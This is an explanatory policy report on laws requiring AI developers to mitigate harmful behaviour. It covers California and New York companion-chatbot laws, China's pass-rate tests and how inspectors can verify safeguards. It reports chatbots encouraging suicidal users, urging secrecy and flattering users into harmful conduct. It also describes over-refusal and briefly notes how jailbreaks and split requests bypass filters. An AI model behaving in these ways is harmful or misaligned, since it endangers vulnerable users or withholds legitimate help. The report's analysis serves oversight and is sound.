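# Legal duties to mitigate harmful AI behaviour: what counts as a mitigation and how it can be verified

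## What a mitigation is and how a law can require one

Legal duties to mitigate harmful AI behaviour require the developer or operator of an AI system to make certain kinds of behaviour by the system rarer or less damaging. California, New York, the European Union and China have all adopted such rules, but the rules differ in what companies must do. Some require a specific measure, such as displaying a crisis line's number in a chatbot. Some set a required result, such as a maximum share of test questions that may produce a prohibited answer. Others leave the company to write its own safety plan and then require it to follow that plan. Outsiders can check different things under each approach, and every approach depends on what the law counts as a mitigation.

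### Behaviour and harm

Harmful behaviour comes in three main kinds. A model may produce harmful content at a user's request, such as instructions for a nerve agent, working malware, or a sexual image of a real person who did not consent. It may harm the user, as when a companion chatbot goes along with a teenager's plan to hurt himself. An agent, which is a model that can run code and operate other software on its own, may do something nobody authorised, such as entering a computer system outside its assignment.

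A system's behaviour is what it outputs or does, while harm is what then happens to someone, which depends on much that the developer does not control. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a language model that invents court cases. An accomplished lawyer should catch the error, but a prison inmate arguing his own case probably will not, so the same output can cause different amounts of harm.

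The difference between behaviour and harm matters to a regulator because a tester can provoke a behaviour and count how often it occurs before anyone suffers, whereas harm usually shows up late and has several causes. It also matters whether the law covers the behaviour of the model or of the product built around it. A filter that deletes a dangerous answer before it reaches the user changes the product but not the model, so testing the model alone and testing the product can give opposite results.

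### Where in the system a mitigation acts

A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harmful behaviour rarer or less damaging. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues at MIT (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, define it by effect, as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Under that definition, a filter that blocks nothing would not be a mitigation, and nobody could say whether a company had a mitigation until they saw test results. Defining a mitigation by its purpose separates the question of whether a company has one from the question of whether it works. A safeguard is a technical mitigation built into the model or the product.

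The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts the practices of the Forum's members, which are large AI developers, into five groups: capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for the wider ecosystem (for example, sharing threat information with governments). The Forum focused on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, so its evidence comes from those areas, but a companion chatbot has most of the same kinds of mitigation.

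Developers can act earliest by filtering the training data. They use keyword filters and classifiers (separate models that sort text into permitted and prohibited) to remove, for example, documents on weapons development. This changes what the model learns, but it has limits. Biology papers that could aid weapons development also serve vaccine research, a model can assemble a dangerous capability from harmless fragments, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, remains experimental, and a little further training may restore what it removed. An inspector who looks only at the finished product sees almost none of this. The evidence is the filter's code, the record of removed documents and tests of what the model can still do, all of which are in the developer's files.

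Refusal training comes later and does not remove the knowledge from the model. The developer shows the model examples of declined requests, or rewards the answers that human raters or another model prefer, until the model declines requests that the developer's policy prohibits. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the change can be shallow. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples sometimes undoes it, and a jailbreak, an input worded to get around the safeguards, may bypass it without changing the model. Stronger refusal training produces false refusals, such as declining to answer an ordinary medical question. Anyone with an account can see a model refuse, so this is the easiest mitigation to spot-check from outside. To learn why the model refused, an inspector needs the written policy, the training examples and the refusal rates for the version now on sale.

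Input and output classifiers screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Some are general language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, and others are trained for the purpose. Those that need the least computation, known as probes, analyse the model's internal activity while it runs. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the product blocks the answer, ends the session or passes the exchange to a human. A stricter threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more innocent users. People may still avoid detection by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. An inspector can check a good deal about these classifiers, because each has a version, a threshold setting and, if the operator keeps one, a log of what it blocked. However, an engineer can easily loosen the threshold,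 or switch the classifier off for one product, without retraining anything.

Access control determines who can use which capabilities. A developer may check identities, release a model to a small group first, or give verified vaccine researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. These measures leave administrative evidence, such as account records, approval criteria and the list of people given access.

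Monitoring relies partly on reviewing conversations after they happen. Stored conversations let staff find patterns that the live filters missed, and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. This will not prevent the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones. A working system produces a record of flagged cases with dates, decisions and follow-up. Monitoring also means that employees read private conversations, which is an awkward drawback when those conversations are about suicide.

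The Forum classes containment of agents as access control because it governs what the model itself can reach. A sandbox is a closed computing environment with limited network and file access; developers may add time limits or require human approval before code runs. These measures limit the damage when the other layers fail, but they do not improve the model's behaviour. Configuration files, permission lists and network logs document the containment, and an inspector can test it directly by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox.

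These are all engineering measures, which make up a minority of what the literature calls mitigation. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and classed only 101 (12%) as technical and security controls. Nine concerned model alignment. The share rises to about 22% if access management, staged deployment and post-deployment monitoring are added, which they class as operational processes. Much of the rest is risk management, testing, documentation and board oversight.

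Experts also consider organisational measures important. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures and identified eight as priorities. Input and output filtering is the only one of the eight that is built into the product; the others include outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The ratings are opinions about effectiveness, and the survey assumed that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it.

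An audit or a risk assessment reduces harm only if somebody acts on the findings. If a law says only that a company must "mitigate" harm, the company could therefore respond by setting up a risk committee and a whistleblower hotline, and cite respectable literature in support, without changing how its model answers. Lawmakers can narrow the term by listing mitigations, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does.

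### Three legal forms and when each works

Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution faced this choice long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Rules on the acting stage prescribe a technology or procedure, as a specified mitigation does in AI law. Rules on the output stage are outcome standards, which fix the result and let the firm choose the means. Rules on the planning stage require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan. A requirement for a company-written framework is a planning-stage rule that also obliges the company to publish its plan and follow it.

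They argue that the right form for a problem depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result, how alike the firms are, and how stable their technology is. If measurement is cheap, an outcome standard lets each firm find the least costly way to meet it. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a remedy and specify it. Plans suit cases where the regulator can neither measure the result cheaply nor work out a remedy, but the firms know their own processes well.

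Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show why a firm may lack the incentive to plan or to carry out its plan. The firm pays a cost *C* to study its hazards, then gains or loses an amount *M* by acting on what it found. Without penalties, it will plan only if the expected value of *M* exceeds *C*, and it will carry out the plan only if *M* turns out to be positive. The regulator can add one penalty for failing to plan and another for failing to carry out the plan. In what they consider the most common case, the firm loses money on both steps, so the law needs both penalties. The expected penalty for failing to carry out the plan must exceed the firm's loss from carrying it out.

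Enforcing plans also discourages firms from writing candid ones. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will save it $1 million, so the study is worth up to $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will find something that benefits only the public, and the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it, the study's expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not do it. An AI developer that must follow its own published framework has a similar reason to keep that framework vague.

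American food inspection gives some idea of how this works in practice. In the 1990s regulators began to require processors to identify the points where contamination could arise, set a limit for each and keep records. Inspectors were continuously present in meat plants, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing all the plans might take up to five more years. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line under inspection was not running, so they read paperwork instead. After three years, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rule. For meat, the Department of Agriculture supplemented the plans with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which were in effect an outcome standard for the part of the problem it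 could measure.

Coglianese and Crum put general-purpose AI in the same category as food. They call management-based regulation "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" it, because such a model has more uses than any regulator could write rules for. This argument is persuasive against rules on how to design and train a model, which is mainly what they mean by prescriptive regulation, but less so against a rule on a single known behaviour. For example, a legislature can specify how a chatbot must respond when a user mentions suicide without mentioning neural networks. Coglianese and Crum themselves allow for performance standards where the problem is well defined and measurable.

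Regulators can also use these forms in sequence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends starting with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Regulators could then turn the practices that prove effective into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Who writes a requirement is a separate matter from how specific it is, and a company's own plan can be more specific than a statute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into its framework for choosing between approaches.

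### One duty, written three ways

A duty worded as "a chatbot must not encourage self-harm" sets a result but no way to measure it. Coglianese and Crum observe that a binding but unmeasurable standard operates much like liability after the fact. An inspector has little to check in advance, and a court applies the duty after a user has come to harm, when it has to decide whether the chatbot's words amounted to encouragement.

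If the duty specified the mitigation, it might require the operator to screen every message for signs of suicidal intent and display a crisis line's number when the classifier flags one. To check compliance, the inspector would ask for the classifier, its threshold and its log, and type in some test messages, which could take an afternoon. These checks would not show whether the chatbot encourages self-harm in conversations the classifier misses, and the operator would have complied even if it does.

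An outcome standard might allow at most one reply in 1,000 to encourage self-harm, in test conversations that the regulator writes and clinicians score. The inspector needs access to the product, the test conversations and the scoring rules, but doesn't need to know how the operator met the standard. The main difficulty is measuring the rate. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a run of 3,000 independent conversations would still contain no failures about 5% of the time, so the regulator needs roughly that many conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. The test conversations must also resemble real ones, some of which go on for weeks, and a developer that knows the test can train its product to pass it.

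Under a company-written framework, the operator would have to assess how its chatbot might encourage self-harm, publish a plan against it, follow the plan and revise it after incidents. The inspector would ask for the plan, the analysis behind it and records of staff carrying it out, such as test results, review decisions and the dates of fixes. Like the meat inspectors, she would then find it hard to judge whether the plan is any good. If the plan promised only "appropriate measures", she would also struggle to show that the operator broke it.

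### What an inspector has to establish

Computer security has a settled vocabulary for this kind of checking. NIST's definition of a *security control assessment*, from the US standards institute, covers whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For AI mitigations the corresponding questions are these:

1. Does the mitigation exist?
2. Does it work?
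3. Is it still running?

An inspector can answer the first question from code, settings and logs. The second requires testing, for example comparing the same model with and without its safeguards. The third requires repeated checks on the live product, because a developer may replace the model, change a threshold or send some users to a different version after the inspection.

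## Chatbots and self-harm: required protocols in California and New York

Companion chatbots are a good first case for those three questions because California and New York both require a measure that anyone can check for. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the product must refer them to a crisis service. Both states also require a wider protocol on suicide and self-harm but leave most of its content to the operator. A product can therefore show the referral every time and still leave a suicidal user worse off.

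### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, an operator can fall under the law even if it never marketed its product as a companion. ChatGPT and Gemini can both qualify, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill that uses the same definition. The Legislature exempted bots that only handle customer service or office work, video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health, and voice assistants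 that do not sustain a relationship.

An operator's central duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide or self-harm. Without one, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express any of these. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

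The operator must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was, and must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

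The referral and the three-hour reminder are specified mitigations, and an inspector could check both with a test account and a clock. The rest of the protocol is closer to a company-written framework. Its weakness is that SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol and publish details of it, but doesn't expressly require them to follow it or revise it after a failure. Coglianese and Lazer thought such rules usually need two penalties, and SB 243 clearly includes only the one for failing to plan, though a court might decide that an operator who ignores its protocol isn't maintaining it.

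### Counting suicidal ideation

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation and for stopping the chatbot from talking about it. A separate clause requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they may not include the resulting measurements in the report, which is limited to the referral count and the protocols.

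SB 243 does not define "evidence-based" or assign an agency to approve methods. Clinicians have questionnaires backed by published research, but these rely on a patient answering set questions, whereas a chatbot operator usually has to infer suicidal thoughts from ordinary conversation. A classifier that the operator has checked against clinicians' judgements would be defensible. An operator might also defend a keyword list from a published paper, although it would miss people who express suicidal thoughts indirectly.

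Users may refer to suicide indirectly. The California Assembly's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a rival bill, reproduces press extracts from the chatbot conversations of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide. When he wrote that he thought about killing himself, the chatbot character objected. In their last exchange, he wrote of coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so. That exchange never mentions suicide, so a filter that examines one message at a time would probably have flagged nothing.

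The referral count is also a poor measure of how well a detector works. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of a million conversations, and the product issues one referral for each conversation it flags. With a sensitive threshold, the classifier might catch 900 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 1% of the others, for a total of 10,890 referrals. With a stricter threshold, it might catch 600 and wrongly flag 0.1%, for a total of 1,599. The published count would fall by 85%, and nobody outside the company could tell that the number of missed conversations had risen from 100 to 400. The count could also fall by that much because fewer suicidal people were using the product.

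An earlier draft of the bill would have required more disclosure. Operators would have had to report how often they had detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot had brought up the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis of that version. The draft also required regular independent third-party audits, with a public summary. Legislators later replaced the audits with self-reporting, and two advocacy groups that had supported the bill, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, moved their support to AB 1064, CalMatters (2025) reported.

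Companies can estimate how common some mental-health emergencies are among their users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, based on OpenAI's data, roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency. Those conditions differ from suicidal ideation, and a sign in a chat is not a diagnosis, but the Legislature could reasonably have required a similar estimate for suicidal ideation.

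### New York's narrower definition and looser verb

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The text, archived by AGORA as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by doing all three of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that remembers its user but never asks unprompted questions about feelings would fall outside this definition, though California's law could still cover it.

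The protocol must "take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" a user's suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. It must include detection and a referral to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the statute does not define an "expression" of self-harm or say what efforts are reasonable beyond the referral.

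New York's protocol addresses what the user expresses, while California's addresses what the chatbot produces. If a chatbot raises suicide with a user who has not mentioned it, California's duty clearly applies, but New York's may not.

New York is stricter than California about reminders. Every user, adult or child, must receive a notice that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day. The law does not require operators to publish their protocols or report referrals, and it does not give injured users a right to sue. The attorney general would have to learn of a faulty protocol from complaints, the press or her own testing.

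### AB 1064 and the problem of proving incapability

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that took a different approach. It would have prohibited operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. According to the California Assembly analysis, these included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; discouraging a child from seeking help; engaging in erotic conversation; and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties, and an injured child could have sued.

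The bill set an outcome standard that permitted almost no failures, because "capable" covers any behaviour that can happen, however rarely. Neither a referral notice nor a well-kept protocol would have helped the operator.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that restrictions this broad might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and critically, which they can't do if the state keeps them away from it. Technology companies had made similar arguments. In its veto request, a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards" (CCIA, 2025). The Assembly analysis reproduces the coalition's example of a chatbot that offers weight-loss tips to a user whose eating disorder it has no way of detecting. The coalition also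 mentioned a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa, where a rule against favouring beliefs over facts gives an odd result.

Supporters disputed that the bill amounted to a ban. Bauer-Kahan told Axios that it targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools for children (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

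Newsom's argument was the stronger one for general-purpose chatbots. No developer can show that a large language model will never produce a given kind of sentence, and after several well-publicised lawsuits an operator could hardly claim that encouragement of self-harm was unforeseeable. The surest way to comply would have been to exclude minors. The weight-loss example is weak, since few people would call ordinary dietary advice encouragement of an eating disorder. The supporters' point about educational tools holds for a narrow product that discusses only algebra. A bill that set a permitted failure rate and a test for measuring it, as China does for generated content, would have met much of the governor's objection while still judging operators by results.

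### Adam's Law

OpenAI and Common Sense Media had each planned a California ballot initiative, and OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). In January 2026 they merged the two into a proposal that included age checks, parental controls and limits on emotional manipulation. Child-safety and civil-society groups objected to the measure and to the way it bypassed the Legislature, and the sponsors halted it. Legislators then included much of its framework in two parallel bills.

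Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The Legislature named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

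Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy in *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" them. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify not running its own tests. If it lets children use the chatbot, it must also take "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. Many come from AB 1064's list, and others are new, such as claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or telling a child to hide their use of it.

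The word "reasonable" distinguishes this list from the one Newsom vetoed. The committee's summary of the June version refers to measures that prevent the listed behaviours, without that qualifier. Under the final text, an operator can defend itself by showing that its measures were reasonable even though they failed, so a court would examine its testing and safeguards as well as the offending conversation.

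Other parts of Adam's Law are specific. By default, a child may chat for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, push notifications are off, and the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is somewhat looser for users aged 16 and over. If the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must either notify a linked parent, if that is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

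SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion to take effect. California statutes usually take effect on the 1 January after enactment, so those duties appear to lapse six months before their replacements start. The suicide protocol and the crisis referral, which cover users of all ages, stay in force throughout.

### How chatbots answer suicidal users

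Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suicide-related questions at five risk levels and recorded whether each chatbot answered directly. None of the three directly answered any very-high-risk question, and the odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question did not differ statistically from the odds for a very-low-risk one, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*. Psychiatric News reported in *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) that the chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk.

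The products also differed in how often they answered directly. Compared with ChatGPT, the adjusted odds ratio for a direct answer was 2.01 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. If ChatGPT answered some type of question directly half the time, Claude would do so about 67% of the time and Gemini about 8%. A direct answer to a question about suicide statistics may be harmless, and refusing to give one may discourage someone who was working up to asking for help, so the lower rate does not show that Gemini is the safest.

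ChatGPT consistently gave users an outdated hotline number instead of 988, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions, study finds*. This matters for the referral duty because an automatic log of referrals would have counted each of those messages as a success.

In a separate study, McBain and colleagues (2025) gave three models the revised Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, which tests whether someone can tell a suitable reply to a suicidal person from an unsuitable one. Two of the models did as well as mental health professionals or better, while Gemini scored about the same as untrained school staff. All three tended to rate replies too favourably. Because the test only covers judging replies, a good score does not show that a model would write a suitable one. The companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results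 are more useful as a guide to what testers should measure than as a description of current products.

Neither study followed one user over weeks, which is how the conversations in the lawsuits developed. Dohnány and colleagues (2025), whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, propose that long use might be worse because of a feedback loop in which the chatbot reinforces a vulnerable user's beliefs and the user's replies lead it to reinforce them further. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which the committee also cites, provides experimental evidence for part of this. In that study, AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often than human answers did. After a single exchange with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. The experiment concerned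 quarrels, so applying it to suicidal users is an inference, though a plausible one.

California's Adam's Law addresses the risk of long use. An operator that turns on chatbot memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds must have controls against "degradation" of its child-safety measures, such as limits on multiturn conversations. The older reminder requirements do much less to address this risk. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texan during a conversation of about four hours before he died by suicide in July 2025. In a conversation of that length, New York's law would require two notices that he was not communicating with a human. California's three-hour reminder would not apply because he was an adult.

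### A referral that appears every time

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every evening for three weeks, and the operator knows his age. He mentions wanting to die in 40 messages. The classifier catches all of them, and each time the product shows a banner with the correct crisis number. Beneath the banner, the chatbot replies that his parents would not understand and that he should keep this between himself and the chatbot. He becomes more isolated and then hurts himself.

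The operator has met SB 243's referral duty 40 times out of 40, and its annual report will show 40 referrals. It is less clear whether it has met the wider duty to maintain a protocol for preventing harmful content. The referral is only one required part of that protocol, so an operator that has a banner and nothing else arguably has no such protocol. If the operator also has a written policy and an output filter, and the filter missed these replies because they never mention suicide, it can argue that it maintained a protocol throughout, and that a remark about a boy's parents is not suicide or self-harm content in any case. If the court agrees, the family has no SB 243 violation to sue over and would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

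Under New York's statute, the operator has detected the boy's statements and made the referrals. The attorney general could still argue that a banner above a reply that urges secrecy is not a reasonable effort at "addressing" suicidal ideation. If a court accepted this argument for all 21 days, the penalty could reach $315,000. This is a good argument, but the statute gives the court no standard for judging it.

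From July 2027 Adam's Law would give the family a much stronger case, because its list of behaviours includes discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult. The operator would have to show that it had taken reasonable measures against such replies. The family's lawyers would ask whether it had ever tested for them, over how many turns, and what it changed afterwards. They would also ask whether anyone at the company had considered whether 40 such messages in three weeks amounted to a credible and imminent threat. Under AB 1064 the operator's efforts would have counted for little, and the dispute would have been over whether it could have foreseen that its chatbot might discourage a child from seeking help.

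An inspector who checked only the banner would pass this product under either state's current law. To find the fault, she would have to read the replies beneath the banner and continue a test conversation until the faulty replies appeared.

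## China's required pass rates for generated content

China, unlike California and New York, judges generative AI services partly by measured results. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it must test the model on a bank of questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks. Two other thresholds cover how often the model refuses questions it should refuse and questions it should answer. The documents that set these outcome standards also prescribe many procedures.

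### Filing a service with the authorities

The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had filed 663 large language models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, by 1 December 2025.

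Article 17 refers to other national rules for the assessment and sets no pass mark. A national standards committee, TC260, set one in February 2024 in technical document TC260-003. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under the document, a provider should assess its service against the criteria and submit the assessment report when it files. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that is already on file.

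The committee then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included government institutes, universities and many of the companies that have to pass the test, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) nevertheless says providers must satisfy it, while CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the final standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. Providers still have a strong reason to comply, because the committee wrote the standard to support filing, and a provider covered by Article 17 cannot lawfully launch without filing.

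### The thresholds

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a group that covers terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and their physical or mental health. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling.

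The provider builds three question banks. The general bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The other two banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, must each have at least 500. An assessor then draws random samples, including some from the training data.

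| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the general bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Model refuses at least 95% |
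| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Model refuses at most 5% |

These figures are the same in both documents, but their legal weight differs. TC260-003 makes all the pass rates requirements and the bank sizes only recommendations. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% figure in its main text but moves the refusal rates, the banks and the sample sizes to an appendix marked "for reference". The main text tells providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, that rule is stricter than the appendix because it allows no errors, but an inspector would find it hard to apply without the numbers.

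The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any further processing, so an output filter cannot raise the score or hide poor training. But the score does not measure how the finished product performs. The standard separately requires keywords, classifiers or similar tools to screen what users type, but sets no minimum for how much they must catch.

A model can also meet a single pass rate across 31 risks while failing completely on some of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum 20 for each of the seven violations of other people's rights. A model that failed all 140 of those questions and passed the rest would score 93%. It would clear the threshold even if every answer it gave on health endangered the user. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum pass rate for each risk, but 20 questions would be far too few to measure that rate.

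### Why refusal needs two thresholds

A system that refuses everything would score 100% on the questions it should refuse. It would also do very well on the general bank, since a refusal contains almost none of the listed risks. It would fail only the third bank, which consists of questions it should answer, because it may refuse at most 5% of them. A system that answers everything would instead fail the bank of questions it should refuse. Refusing at random would not work at any rate, because a model must distinguish the two kinds of question to refuse at least 95% of one bank and at most 5% of the other.

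The Chinese documents require the bank of answerable questions to include questions close to the sensitive subjects, with at least 20 on each of a list of topics that includes China's political system, ethnicity, history, gender and health. This makes the test harder than one that asked only for recipes, which almost any model would pass. A keyword filter that blocked every mention of an ethnic group would fail.

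Cui and colleagues found this problem when they put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models and scored both how compliant the answers were and how often the models refused. Some models had high compliance scores largely because they refused ambiguous or borderline questions, while others complied about as well and refused less. The two kinds of model would have ranked together on compliance rates alone.

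Equal limits of 5% can allow very different numbers of errors in use. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 should be refused. A model at both limits would wrongly answer 5,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 5 million. The second figure overstates the wrong refusals for most services, because everyday requests are easier to recognise as harmless than the questions in the bank. But even a small false refusal rate affects many people when nearly all requests are legitimate.

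### What 300 or 1,000 questions can establish

With a sample of 300 questions, a model passes the first refusal test if it refuses at least 285, so it may answer up to 15. A model that truly refuses only 93% of such questions falls short of the required 95% and would answer 21 of the 300 on average. It still has about a 10% chance of answering 15 or fewer and passing, according to the binomial distribution. If the provider drew five independent samples and reported the best, that chance would rise to about 40%. Neither document limits how many samples a provider may draw.

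A sample of this size can also fail models that meet the standard. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% passes only about 57% of the time, and a model needs a true rate of roughly 96.7% to pass 19 times out of 20. The regulator has to decide whether wrongly failing a model matters more than wrongly passing one. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 95%, it would have to allow no more than 8 answered questions out of 300, instead of 15.

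Larger samples make it easier to tell models that meet the required pass rate from those that don't. On the general bank, a model whose true pass rate is 88% has less than a 3% chance of reaching 90% in a sample of 1,000.

These calculations treat each question as an independent draw from a very large pool. If the bank held only the minimum 500 questions and the model always refused the same 465 of them, its chance of passing would fall from 10% to about 3%, because 300 questions would cover most of the bank. The test would measure the model's refusal rate on the bank more reliably, but it would provide no more information about what users ask.

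A perfect score has limits too. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Under this rule, confirming a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily requests. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 300,000. Lowering the bound to 100 failures a day would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

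Questions designed to provoke bad answers are unlike ordinary requests, so a 10% failure rate on a bank of them does not mean that 10% of all answers are bad. If one request in 1,000 were as provocative as those questions, then at that failure rate a service with 100 million daily requests would give about 10,000 bad answers a day to such requests. Random sampling does not model attackers, because they search for inputs that fail.

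### Who writes, runs and marks the test

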